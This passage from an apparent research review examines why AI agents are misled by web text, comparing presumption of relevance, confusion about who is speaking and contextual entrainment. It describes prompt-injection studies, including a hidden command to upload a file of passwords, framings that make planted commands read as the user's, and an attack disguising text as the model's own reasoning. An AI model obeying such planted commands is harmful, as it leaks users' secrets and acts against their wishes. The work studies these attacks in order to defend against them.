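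A comparison with people is more suggestive. Lachenmaier and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shaikh and colleagues, who found that models are 77.5 per cent less likely than people to check common ground, for instance by asking what the other person means, and often presume it instead. If models only copied human conversation in pretraining, they should check about as often as people do, so some later stage of training may have strengthened the habit of presuming. Researchers could test this by giving the same distracting text to a base model and its instruction-tuned version.

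### Questions that take a falsehood for granted

If models presume relevance, they should readily accept what a question takes for granted. The most direct tests use questions with false presuppositions. *CREPE* found that the systems of 2022 were moderately good at identifying what a question presupposed but poor at judging whether it was true.

Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, wrote 1,104 prompts that placed a German politician at another party's conference. They chose events so unlikely that they expected people to reject them at once. One prompt asked whether the far-right AfD resented that its co-leader had held a language course at the conference of the centre-right CDU. Llama-3-8B replied that the party did, and made up criticism from AfD members.

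Lachenmaier and colleagues took real policy positions from an official website that helps German voters compare parties. Their 882 loaded questions asked, for example, whether voters had found out that a party favours something it opposes. Both studies ran every prompt three times on each of the same three models, and annotators judged from each reply whether the model had accepted the falsehood, rejected it or left the matter unclear.

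| Model | Invented events: accepted | Invented events: rejected | False policy positions: accepted | False policy positions: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 84% | 41% | 38% |
| Llama-3-8B | 50% | 16% | 31% | 21% |
| Mistral-7B | 92% | 2% | 64% | 10% |

All three models date from 2024 and two of them are small, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. How the rates vary with plausibility is more informative. GPT-4o accepted four times as many false policy positions, which sound plausible, as invented events. In the study of invented events, it accepted 18 per cent of the falsehoods when the politician's supposed activity was normal for a conference, such as giving a speech, and 2 per cent when it was odd, such as karaoke. For Llama the figures were 58 and 43 per cent. People similarly accept that a colleague has a car but balk at her having a camel. However,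 Sieker and colleagues point out that nobody has comprehensively studied how people reply to false presuppositions, so there is no human rate to compare with these.

A model might accept a false premise because it doesn't know the premise is false. To check for this, Lachenmaier and colleagues also asked about each position directly, with one question whose right answer was yes and another whose right answer was no, and they asked each question three times. When GPT-4o answered all six direct questions correctly, it rejected the matching falsehood on all three attempts in only 53 per cent of cases. Mistral, with the same perfect record, accepted the falsehood all three times in a third of cases. Ignorance therefore can't be the whole explanation. It does matter, because GPT-4o accepted the falsehood on every attempt in 85 per cent of the cases where it consistently got the facts wrong.

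The direct questions also point to a rival explanation, which is that models tend to agree. GPT-4o answered 90 per cent of them correctly when the right answer was yes and 64 per cent when it was no. Mistral's gap was wider, at 80 and 43 per cent. The models had nothing to accommodate here, because they were asked openly whether something was true. Lachenmaier and colleagues compare this tendency to *face-saving*, people's habit of avoiding contradiction to spare each other embarrassment. It probably explains some of the accommodation too.

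If so, the studies are weaker evidence about agents than they first appear. The falsehoods came from the user, whom the model is meant to help and might be reluctant to contradict. An agent can doubt a comment on a hotel page without contradicting the user. The user also has authority over the task and usually knows what they want, so accepting a user's premise is often reasonable when accepting a stranger's would not be. Supporting the inheritance view requires evidence that models give too much credit to text from third parties.

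### Judging passages for a search engine

Search researchers have collected evidence of that kind while evaluating search engines. They need to know which passages are relevant to which queries, and paying people to judge this is slow, so they increasingly ask models. The passages come from the web, and the model has no reason to please the people who wrote them.

In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2024), Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues tested nine models on about 4,200 passages that professional assessors had graded from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The assessors counted 33 per cent as relevant, meaning a grade of 2 or 3. Depending on the wording of the instructions, Claude 3 Opus counted 50 to 71 per cent as relevant, and Cohere's Command-R+ counted 70 to 84 per cent. Models were much more reliable when they rejected a passage. With the plainest instructions,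 Claude 3 Opus was right about 92 per cent of the passages it called irrelevant and 49 per cent of those it called relevant.

The bias has persisted in more recent open models. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, found that four small models graded passages too high in 45 to 67 per cent of cases and too low in 5 to 12 per cent. The models rarely gave an irrelevant passage the top grade and more often called it somewhat relevant. Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, found a similar imbalance in two larger models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B, which wrongly accepted about a fifth to a quarter of passages and wrongly rejected 3 to 5 per cent. *NormasTCU* (2026) found the same bias in a Brazilian Portuguese collection, and asking the models to explain their judgements didn't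 reduce it.

This is the best evidence for the inheritance view, and it is more striking because a model grading relevance has explicit instructions to consider that a passage may be useless. An agent making a booking has no such reminder, so any lean towards relevance could well be stronger there.

Yu, Li and colleagues also showed models two passages at a time, in both orders, and asked which was better. When the answer stayed the same, the models picked the better passage in 85 to 93 per cent of cases. This suggests that they can often tell good passages from bad but set too low a standard for accepting them, as a reader who presumed relevance would. But swapping the order reversed the answer for 24 to 45 per cent of pairs, so their ability to compare passages is also limited.

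Some models don't label too many passages as relevant. In the tests by Alaofi and colleagues, GPT-4o with the plainest instructions labelled 32 per cent of passages relevant, almost exactly the human rate. *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023) reports a model that labelled passages irrelevant more often than the assessors did. Its instructions included a description of what the searcher wanted and a longer account of what would count as relevant. When Alaofi and colleagues adapted those instructions for queries that came without such descriptions, GPT-4 labelled 57 per cent of passages relevant. The models and the collections differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that models lean towards labelling passages relevant when their instructions don't specify exactly what the searcher needs.

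### When a passage repeats the query

Alaofi and colleagues noticed that the passages the models wrongly accepted often contained the words of the query. They therefore made meaningless passages of 100 randomly drawn words and inserted the query at a random point in each. With the simplest instructions, GPT-4 graded about 26 per cent of these passages as perfectly relevant.

The inheritance view does not easily explain this result. A reader who presumes relevance looks for what an author wanted to convey, and a string of random words conveys nothing. GPT-4 seems to have responded to matching words instead. Alaofi and colleagues add that word matching also influences human judges, so the habit isn't peculiar to machines, but it differs from presuming relevance.

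Yu, Li and colleagues separated words from meaning more carefully. They took passages that both people and models had judged irrelevant and added one sentence at the start. For the query "do goldfish grow", one version answered without using the query's words, saying that these orange cyprinids get bigger throughout their lives. A second used the words without answering, presenting "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of word grouping. A third repeated the query. The real answer usually earned only a 1 or a 2. The word-grouping sentence also raised grades, and it raised those from Google's Gemma about as much as the real answer did. With the bare query added, Gemma gave most of the passages the top grade of 3. Alibaba's Qwen mostly kept its grade at 0 for the word-grouping sentence and was fairly robust to the bare query.

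Better models may no longer make the crudest form of this mistake. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, inserted queries and keywords into random passages up to three times, and GPT-4o gave at most 1 per cent of these passages a relevance score of 2 or 3. But the trick still works on some recent models. Vo and colleagues found that inserting an English query raised Qwen3-32B's rate of wrongly accepted passages from 26 to 38 per cent.

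Tamber and Lin also report that when they added a random sentence to the start of a relevant passage, GPT-4o still gave the passage a perfect score 53 per cent of the time, and a score of at least 2 in 98 per cent of cases. On their scale, a 2 is correct for an answer hidden among extraneous material, so only the perfect scores were mistakes. Those mistakes would help an attacker who wants to smuggle a sentence into search results. But the result is less bad for GPT-4o than it looks, because a model that gives a good passage full marks despite a stray sentence has, in a sense, disregarded the sentence.

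Alaofi and colleagues also tested explicit claims of relevance. They put a sentence in front of irrelevant passages stating that the passage was dedicated to the query and contained the exact answer. Most of the large models resisted this claim better than they resisted inserted query words. Claude 3 Opus erred by an average of 0.17 grades with the claim and 0.53 with the query inserted, and Meta's Llama 3 70B by 0.11 and 0.72. Three of the four smaller models made larger errors with the claim than with the query. The large models' resistance to the claim is consistent with relevance theory, which holds that every open attempt to communicate already conveys that it is worth reading, so saying so adds little. But models that discount an author's assurance and still respond to matching vocabulary don't look much like people reasoning about an author.

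### Whether it counts as a presumption

Some researchers object to describing models in these terms. *Pragmatics beyond Humans* (2026) argues that research on how models handle meaning still relies on theories made for people. It recommends the Rational Speech Act framework, a probabilistic approach that treats understanding as estimating what a speaker probably meant. Sieker and colleagues likewise doubt that models should be expected to treat presuppositions as people do, because models work from statistical patterns in text. Results can also depend on small changes in wording. Earlier work had found that models were weak at acknowledging users' mistaken beliefs. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* tested nine models with 18 ways of expressing a belief, such as "I think" and "I suppose", and found that this weakness shrank or disappeared with some of them.

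The inheritance view can survive this objection if it is restated without any claim about what goes on in a model's mind. On this version, a model presumes relevance if, judging by its output, it treats the inclusion of a passage as evidence that the passage is useful. This definition is probabilistic, so a model that presumes relevance should give a detail more weight when a helpful speaker chose it than when somebody picked it at random, as in the earlier calculation. If researchers keep a passage fixed and change only the account of how it came to be there, its influence on the output should change. If its influence stays the same, something other than a presumption explains the model's mistakes, even if they resemble human ones.

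None of the studies of false premises or relevance grades ran this test. They show that some models accept too much. A presumption of relevance would explain this, but so would a tendency to agree or a response to familiar words.

An agent has some grounds for presuming relevance that a commuter on a train lacks. A search engine picked the page in response to the agent's query, so the page as a whole is more likely to be relevant than one chosen at random. But the search engine didn't pick each sentence. The note about the pool and the line about the itinerary came along with the room rates, and an agent that presumes everything on the page is relevant because the page was picked is making a mistake that the inheritance view would lead us to expect.

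### What the view predicts

If models presume relevance, on-topic text should mislead them more than off-topic text. A reader who expects a passage to matter looks for a way it could. Such a reader can easily see how a comment that the conference has moved might matter, but will find no use for a football score on the same page and will disregard it. GPT-4o's acceptance rates for speeches and karaoke follow a similar pattern, but with plausibility in place of topic. However, even a reader who presumes nothing would find useless text harder to recognize when it is on topic. Finding that on-topic text misleads models more would therefore support the view only weakly, while finding no difference would be strong evidence against it.

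The view also predicts that cancelling the presumption in words should help. A person who learns that somebody chose the details at random stops looking for their point, and a model told that nobody selected the following material for its task should likewise rely on it less. Sato and colleagues give some reason to think words can have such an effect. When they gave models short accounts of Grice's theory or relevance theory before asking about irony, hints and the like, accuracy rose by up to 9.6 percentage points. For larger models, merely naming a theory brought gains of around 1 to 3 per cent.

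The other two explanations give less reason to expect a notice about selection to help. If a model obeys a planted command because it sounds like the user, the command will still sound like the user after the notice. If a word becomes more probable just because it has appeared, a remark about who selected it shouldn't undo the effect. But a notice might work just by making the model more careful, so a fair test would compare it with a general warning to read closely that doesn't mention selection.

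Finally, the apparent purpose of a text should matter. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* comes closest to testing this. It compares two equally coherent kinds of unsupported premise, only one of which can be used to work out the answer. In a question about the cost of a trip, for example, an unsupported train fare would be usable, but a remark about the train's colour would not. Models adopted only the usable kind. The test items contained no contrary fact, so the models weren't overriding anything they had read.

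The view predicts that result, since a usable premise looks as though someone put it there for the solver. But a model that needs a number may take whichever one is available without presuming anything about who supplied it. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could give an agent the same train fare in two notes, one addressed to whoever is planning this trip and the other to a different traveller about a different journey. The fare is equally usable in both, but if the inheritance view is right, the agent should rely on it more in the note that seems meant for the agent.

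## The view that models mistake who is speaking

The second explanation of injection is that an agent acts on a planted line because it mistakes the line for the user's. On the inheritance view, by contrast, the agent acts because it takes the line to matter to its task. An employee will usually carry out a puzzling request from the boss but would ignore the same request from a stranger. Similarly, an agent may register that emailing an itinerary has nothing to do with booking a room, and email it anyway because it treats the instruction as the user's. That mistake is about authority, so teaching the agent to judge relevance better would not help much.

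### Separating instructions from data

The idea goes back to early work on indirect injection. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023) argued that applications built on language models "blur the line between data and instructions". Until then, researchers had assumed that an attacker would type to the model directly. Greshake and colleagues showed that indirect attacks worked on Bing's chatbot and on code-completion tools. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He is adapting an older computer security term, "confused deputy", for a system that an attacker can manipulate into using its powers for the attacker's benefit.

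*Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) introduced SEP, a test of this problem with 9,160 cases. The programmer Simon Willison gives a simplified example in *SEP Dataset*. The system prompt asks the model to modernise a text, which consists of the opening sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* followed by a "priority question" about which river runs through London. The model fails if its output contains "Thames", because it has answered a question it should have treated as part of the text. According to *ASIDE* (2025), none of the models originally tested separated instructions from data reliably, and neither better prompts nor fine-tuning solved the problem.

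London's river has no bearing on Jane Austen, so a model that answers "Thames" to a question about the river during a task about Austen seems more likely to have taken the question as a request from someone entitled to an answer than to have judged it relevant to the task. But the output alone can't show whether the model misjudged whose question it was, or judged correctly and answered anyway.

Success is just as ambiguous, because a model may resist an injection because the text came from a web page or only because the wording matches a familiar attack. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these apart using a version of GPT-3.5 that they had trained to resist such attacks. The system prompt set out when the model should refuse a request, and the user then made a request that it should refuse. The researchers added a sentence telling the model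 to ignore the constraints, either in the user's message or in the system prompt, where it carried real authority. The trained model refused 99.8 per cent of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2 per cent when it was in the system prompt. The original model's rates were 100 and 74 per cent, so its behaviour depended more on the source.

They then trained Llama-3-8B on harmless examples only, so that it had no attacks to memorise, but it still learned shortcuts. When they swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's answers hardly changed, because it had learned which kinds of task usually came from the system. It also gave more weight to whatever came nearest the start of the text. In one test, adding a few bland sentences before the main instruction cut the rate at which it resisted an attack from 100 per cent to below 50.

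### How role probes work

These experiments infer what a model perceives from what it does. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell tried to measure perception directly. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its *hidden state*, and revises that list layer by layer. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the hidden states. A *role probe* predicts which role the model assigns to a token.

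A probe trained on ordinary conversations with their labels could score well by learning the style of the text and nothing about the labels, because style varies with the label in those conversations. Text labelled as the user's tends to look like questions and requests, and text labelled as the model's reasoning tends to look like somebody working through a problem.

Ye and colleagues removed this confound by holding the words constant. For each model, they took 250 passages from collections of web text and made five copies of each, labelled as system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool text. Since the copies contain the same words, the probe can distinguish them only by how the label affects the hidden states of those words. The researchers left the hidden states of the label tokens out of the training data. They also added filler text where a role would otherwise have appeared later in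 the sequence than the others, so that the probe couldn't rely on position.

For a token *t* with hidden state *h*, the probe gives a probability for each role. *Userness* is P(user | *h*), the probability that the token is in a user message. The researchers define scores for the other roles, including reasoning and tool output, in the same way. They accepted a probe only if it also identified roles correctly in real conversations, which were not in its training data.

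### When style and label conflict

The researchers first applied the probes to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open models, about growing tomatoes. With the correct labels, the tokens of the model's reasoning averaged 85 per cent on the reasoning score, and the user's tokens averaged 3 per cent. The researchers then deleted every label. The reasoning still scored 83 per cent, although a probe that had learned only the effect of labels should have had nothing left to detect. Finally, they labelled the whole conversation as one user message. The reasoning again scored 85 per cent, with a Userness of 2 per cent.

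Writing in the style of a role therefore affects the hidden states much as the role's label does, and in this conversation the style had the stronger effect. The researchers then tested 200 conversations on four models, putting a tool label on text that real users had written. An agent faces the same situation when a web page contains a command phrased like a user's.

| Model | Userness under a user label | Userness under a tool label | Tool score under a tool label |
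|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Changing the labels lowered Userness by between 3 and 12 points. If the labels alone had determined Userness, it would have fallen to about zero. But the table doesn't show that the hidden states lacked information about the label. A probe measures only certain directions in the hidden states, and a model could encode the true source in another direction.

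Position, like style, can override a label. In gpt-oss-20b, the probe gave high system scores to text near the start of the context, whether or not that text had a system label. It gave a score of only about 5 per cent to a genuine system prompt that began at the hundredth token. This fits Wang, Jiang and colleagues' finding that their model gave weight to the start of its input.

### From confusion to obedience

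To test whether a model's internal misreading of who is speaking affects what it does, Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of passwords and other secrets. They kept the command the same but wrote 212 framings for it. Some stated that the text came from the user or from a tool. Others imitated the message formats of other models, and 30 surrounded the command with text that gave no hint of a speaker. The researchers measured Userness on the command alone, before the agent produced any output, and ran 1,000 trials.

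The agent uploaded the file in 2 per cent of the trials where the command had the lowest Userness. The rate rose almost steadily with Userness, to 70 per cent in the highest group. Framings that attributed the command to the user made up 24 per cent of the total but all of the top 5 per cent by Userness, so an attacker can apparently gain some of a user's authority just by attributing a command to the user.

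The researchers used a regression to test whether those framings were simply more persuasive, with Userness rising alongside their success. Userness still predicted success among framings that claimed the same role. They estimated that a rise of ten percentage points in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

All 1,000 trials used gpt-oss-20b, which is an unusually easy target. In another of the paper's experiments, it obeyed ordinary injections 26 per cent of the time, while the other models obeyed them at most 2 per cent of the time. The trials show that confusion is correlated with obedience in a model that often obeys injections, but they are weaker evidence about models that seldom do.

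Models can also confuse roles without an attacker. In a longer write-up of the work, Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in which Claude writes something that sounds like a command from the user, then treats it as a real one in later turns. An agent that did this before a payment could approve its own purchase. Because no third party has written anything, confusion about the speaker explains the mistake better than a presumption that authors choose their words for a reader.

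### Voice and sense

The paper opens with an attack that disguises an attacker's text as the model's own reasoning. The attack succeeded in about 60 per cent of attempts against six OpenAI models that otherwise almost always refused the same requests. When the researchers varied the text's justification for complying, plausible justifications worked 63 per cent of the time and absurd ones, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60 per cent. But when they had a model reword the text in plainer language and keep its argument, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent.

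This is hard to explain on the inheritance view, since the colour of a shirt has no bearing on any of the requests. The models seem to have accepted the conclusion because of how the text sounded, without checking whether the reasons supported it. Ye and colleagues explain that a model would gain nothing from reasoning if it reconsidered every conclusion it had already reached, so it learns to trust text that it takes for its own thoughts.

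That explanation also limits how far the result carries over to ordinary web pages. A model doesn't give its users the same trust. The six models refused nearly all the harmful requests when users made them directly, so mistaking a planted command for the user's would not have been enough to make them comply. A planted command that sounds like the user has to ask for something the agent would do for the user, and whether the request makes sense could matter a good deal. An agent might send an itinerary to an unknown address if the user seemed to ask for it, but still balk at sending it to every hotel in the city.

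Most page text, such as the comment that the conference has moved, doesn't sound like the user or the model's reasoning. Plausibility seems to affect whether models accept such claims. GPT-4o, for example, accepted many more false policy positions than far-fetched stories about politicians. The 60 and 63 per cent figures are good evidence about text that imitates the most trusted voice in the context, but weak evidence about everything else on a page.

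The attack may also be becoming outdated. Ye and colleagues report that the leading closed models can now mostly resist it. They think these models have learned to be suspicious of text that resembles their own reasoning, but still don't perceive roles correctly.

### Recognising an injection and obeying it anyway

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that models register that something is wrong when they read an injection. One would not expect this if models obeyed injections only because they mistook them for the user's words. The researchers trained probes on eight open models to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection, whether or not the model then obeyed it. They tested the probes on attacks, tasks and system prompts that were all absent from the probes' training data. Given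 one turn with an injection and one without, the best probe for each model scored the turn with the injection higher 93 to 98 per cent of the time. The probes did even better on the two models for which the researchers rewrote injections until they succeeded.

A probe may pick up a signal that the model never uses. But some models also state the danger explicitly. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, cite a result from the same study on 634 turns in which the probe correctly flagged an injection to Qwen3-8B. In 47 per cent of them, the model acknowledged the risk in its written reasoning but did nothing to guard against it. In another 31 per cent, it didn't discuss the risk.

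Dong and colleagues also had the models choose between pairs of opposing statements at the start of their reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, the preference that best separated injected turns from clean ones was for the statement that a tool output contained a directive about how it should respond. That statement describes the command's source almost correctly, yet Qwen3-8B was the model that attackers hijacked most often. The figures cover both turns where it resisted and turns where it obeyed, so they don't prove that it identified the source when it obeyed, but they make it unlikely that misperception alone explains the hijackings.

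An intervention supports the same conclusion. Whenever the probe flagged an injection, the researchers started the model's reasoning with a short warning about it. On a set of difficult cases, the attack success rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 47.2 to 2.9 per cent. Once warned, the model could evidently tell the attacker's request from the user's. But the defence works by inserting text into the model's reasoning, so it probably benefits from the same trust that the attack in Ye and colleagues' paper exploits.

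Gupta and Tembey tested two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, with an adapted role probe that measured how closely the untrusted text resembled system text. Successful attacks scored higher than harmless prompts about 80 per cent of the time on both models, while failed attacks did so 63 and 76 per cent of the time, respectively. Role confusion was therefore associated with success here too, but the extent to which the model's attention had moved away from the instruction it was supposed to follow tracked success more closely. That measure ranked successful attacks above harmless prompts 95 and 89 per cent of the time. The shift in attention may be closer to the real cause. Alternatively, it may occur at a later stage, when the model has already begun to act on the injected text, in which case it would predict success better whatever the cause was.

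### Whether the confusion is the cause

Ye and colleagues claim that role confusion causes injections to succeed, but most of their evidence is that the two rise together. Owain Mogford, a professional security tester, repeated part of the work on gpt-oss-20b with 16 harmful prompts and found the same pattern. Mogford doubted the causal claim, however, and compared the probe to a thermometer, which can show that a patient is ill even though cooling it wouldn't cure them.

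Mogford tested whether what the probe measures causes the attack to succeed by altering the model's hidden states while leaving the text unchanged. Pushing the states along the direction the probe uses to detect reasoning barely changed how often the attack worked. Pushing them along a direction chosen to separate compliance from refusal also had little effect, so the method was too weak to show anything. Replacing the hidden states of the whole injected passage with those of its plainly worded version cut success from 75 to 25 per cent, but a random change of the same size cut it by as much. Mogford still leaned towards the view that the probe's measurement tracks success without causing it, because about 95 per cent of the difference between the two versions lay outside the directions the probe uses, and because the probe no longer predicted success among texts in the same style.

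One of the paper's authors replied that the probe's directions only measure role confusion, so pushing along them need not have any effect. On this account, the causal argument rests on the design of the 1,000 trials, which varied only the framing of the command. Obedience can't have caused the Userness, because the researchers measured Userness first. A third factor that caused both Userness and obedience would have to vary with the real labels when the words stay the same, respond to false claims about the speaker, and influence whether the model complies. The author argues that anything meeting all three conditions would be the model's sense of role, or part of it.

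This is a good argument, but "a component of it" is a broad phrase. A user label indicates both who wrote a passage and that the passage needs a response. A false claim about the speaker might convey only that a response is needed, so that the model treats the command as a request to act on without identifying who made it. Ye and colleagues could fairly call that role confusion, but it would be different from mistaking a stranger for the user, and telling the model who wrote the page might not fix it.

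Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, had more success in changing behaviour by altering a model's internal states. They gave Qwen-2.5-7B prompts that asked it to carry out a command, and others that asked it to summarise a note containing the same command. A probe could distinguish the two from the hidden states even when quotation marks, a reliable clue in its training, were misleading. Altering the hidden states along the probe's direction had little effect in the middle layers, but in later layers it changed the model's choice of tool in 82 to 98 per cent of cases. However, the prompts in that test differed in which tool the user wanted, not in whether the command was an instruction or data. In a separate test, damping the same direction reduced attack success from 46 to 26 per cent. This is better evidence of a causal role than a correlation would be, but it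 comes from one small, older model, and most of the successful attacks still succeeded.

### Harm without a command

Role confusion can explain why an agent obeys a line it should have ignored, but it is much less useful for explaining the effect of text that asks for nothing. An agent that believes the comment about the conference may know that an anonymous guest wrote it. The writer of the note about the pool doesn't claim anyone's authority, and the note could make the agent pick a worse hotel even if the agent is right about who wrote it.

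Ye and colleagues speculate that roles could leak in subtler ways. For example, the cheerful tone of a product page might make an agent more enthusiastic, and so more likely to buy. They have done only early tests, with mixed results. Mentions of cockroaches on pages selling food didn't put agents off buying it, but the researchers say text could shift agents' trust and scepticism. Even if this is common, it would be a different process from mistaking a command for the user's.

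Always knowing who is speaking wouldn't be enough for good behaviour either, because an agent would still have to work out that the user's request covers entering the confirmation code but not emailing the itinerary.

### What the view predicts

This view differs most sharply from the inheritance view on whether a command's voice or its topic matters more. Suppose a hotel page contains one of two commands. The first is about the booking and reads like a notice from the hotel, and the second is unrelated to the booking but reads like a message from the user. Agents should obey the first more often if they mostly go by relevance, and the second if they mostly go by who seems to be speaking. A fair test would also include the other two combinations of voice and topic, and would keep the commands equally harmful.

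The view also predicts that voice affects belief. An agent should more readily accept that the conference has moved if the sentence sounds like a correction from the user than if it sounds like a guest's comment. Stray facts in ordinary page prose should not cause harm in this way, so any loss of accuracy they cause needs another explanation.

A notice about who wrote the page might help more than one about who selected it, although an attacker can write such a notice too. In the 1,000 trials, framings that presented the command as tool output tended to have low Userness, so wording can lower a passage's apparent authority as well as raise it.

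If models mistake who is speaking, a signal of source that attackers cannot imitate should work better than a notice, even in a model that was never trained on attacks. *ASIDE* offers some support for this. It rotates the numerical representation of every data token, so a word in a web page enters the model in a different form from the same word in an instruction. With this change, models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families separated instructions from data better, even though they had only standard training with no special safety examples.

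Finally, if this view is right, a lasting defence should be visible in a model's internal representations. Planted commands should have low Userness, even in unfamiliar wordings, if the model has learned to perceive roles. If it has only memorised attacks, their Userness should stay high even though the model refuses the familiar ones. Researchers can check this on open models by running the same role probes before and after training, but only the companies that own closed models can run this check on them.

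## The view that any text in context shifts the output

An agent could also go wrong without assuming anything about why a text is there or who wrote it. On the deflationary view, text influences a language model just by being in its context. After an agent reads a hotel page that mentions an exhibition centre, the word "exhibition" becomes more likely in whatever it writes next, and the effect would be the same if the word had come from a cookie notice.

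### How earlier words affect the next one

To choose its next token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of a token *t* with logit ℓ(*t*) is

e^ℓ(*t*) / Σ e^ℓ(*s*),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If one logit rises by 4 and the others stay the same, that token's odds grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55.

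The context affects the logits through *attention heads*, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the point where the model is predicting the next one. Each head takes a weighted average of information from the tokens so far and adds it to the model's running calculation. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 1,024 heads. A head may carry information about who wrote a passage, but it can also pass along a word without information about who wrote it.

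### Measuring the pull of a word

Niu and colleagues, who named contextual entrainment, put a short text in front of simple factual questions and recorded how the logits changed. Their facts covered 15 relations, such as countries and their capitals, companies and their headquarters, and fruits and their colours. For a question about the colour of mangoes on the inside, the text could be:

- related: "On the inside, bananas are white";
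- irrelevant: "The capital of Canada is Ottawa";
- random: a single word drawn from a collection of American English, such as "Promotion";
- counterfactual: "On the inside, bananas are green".

In the first three cases, they tracked the correct answer (orange) and the distracting word (white, Ottawa or Promotion). The averages for Llama-3.1-8B were as follows.

| Text before the question | Distracting word: change in logit | Distracting word: probability | Correct answer: change in logit | Correct answer: probability |
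|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | +4.08 | 0.5% → 3% | +0.75 | 39% → 47% |
| Irrelevant | +4.92 | 0.01% → 0.25% | −1.23 | 38% → 35% |
| Random | +4.01 | 0.03% → 0.35% | −1.17 | 38% → 34% |

The distracting word also gained in GPT-2 XL and three other Llama models, one of them tuned to follow instructions.

A random word's logit rose about as much as a related word's, as the deflationary view predicts. The inheritance view predicts that on-topic text will mislead models more, but the table suggests that this could also happen without a presumption of relevance. Related words started with higher logits because they were the right kind of answer, so a similar increase left them much more probable.

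But a random word in the context almost never becomes the answer. Its probability rises by about 0.3 percentage points, while the correct answer's falls by 4 or 5 points. Most of the lost probability must go to words that weren't in the context, so the promotion of context words can't fully explain the drop.

### Switching heads off

To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues attached a switch to every head in Llama-3.1-8B and used gradient descent to learn which ones to turn off. The procedure rewarded combinations that raised the correct answer's logit relative to the distracting word's, and penalised turning off many heads. They tested the result on facts the search had not used.

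For capital cities, the search selected 36 attention heads. In the original model, a distracting sentence raised the wrong capital's average rank in the vocabulary from 1,757th to 38th. With those heads turned off, the same sentence raised it only from 1,707th to 1,290th. The model still recalled other facts and did almost as well as before on arithmetic, spelling and translation exercises.

The search picked a different set of 30 to 110 heads for each relation, and Niu and colleagues concluded that the heads are specific to a task. That conclusion now looks too strong. When they repeated the search for capital cities, any two runs shared only 32 to 55 per cent of the heads that either had found, though chance would give 3 to 5 per cent. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, searched for heads in the same model across 19 relations at once. Of the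 80 heads they found, 75 also turned up in at least one search on a single relation, and switching off the shared set worked slightly better on average than switching off a set made for the relation in question. But a set found for one relation still worked best on that relation, and better on similar relations than on unrelated ones.

*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) measured how much more likely a model is to produce a whole sentence that has appeared in its context. Switching off a shared 2 to 4 per cent of attention heads roughly halved the effect in six models, while switching off the same number at random changed almost nothing. This entrainment therefore looks like a general tendency with some local variation.

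### Sensitivity to meaning

Niu and colleagues found that false sentences distract models more than true ones, which is hard to explain if models merely repeat what they have seen. They asked models where Greece is after showing them either "Japan is in Asia" or "Japan is in Africa". The false sentence boosted "Africa" as an answer more than the true one boosted "Asia". Each continent appeared once, so the number of appearances can't explain the difference. The models must have registered something about how "Africa" fits with "Japan".

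The model may have reacted to "Africa" without judging the sentence false, because the word is surprising in that position and surprising words may have a larger effect. If the model did recognise the falsehood, it reacted in the opposite way to a vigilant reader, who would give the sentence less weight. A reader who presumed relevance and lacked vigilance might give it more weight, since a surprising claim would change more of what they believe.

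Related text can also help. Given the prompt "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B favoured words like "love" and "football". When a sentence saying that Russians speak Russian was added before the prompt, the model favoured "Spanish", which the context didn't contain.

The detailed results complicate this. Across the questions about national languages, a related sentence raised the correct answer's probability from 23 to 56 per cent, but an irrelevant factual sentence raised it just as much, and a random word lowered it to 18 per cent. It seems that any plain statement of fact led the model to treat the text as a list of facts. This effect goes beyond repetition and fits the inheritance view rather well, because it depends on writers continuing with the same kind of text. For most other relations, however, irrelevant sentences lowered the correct answer's probability.

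Other researchers have found clearer cases in which the meaning of irrelevant text affects answers. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) put "Honda Civic, produced by Honda" before a question about the original language of the film *A Secret*, and Llama-3 changed its answer from French to Japanese. The model apparently combined Honda's country with the kind of answer the question called for. The researchers examined 500 answers that had become likely only because of irrelevant context, and 71 per cent fitted this pattern.

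Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, call such influence *semantic leakage*. GPT-4o completed "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". All 13 models they tested showed the effect, and the Llama models tuned to follow instructions generally showed it more than their base versions.

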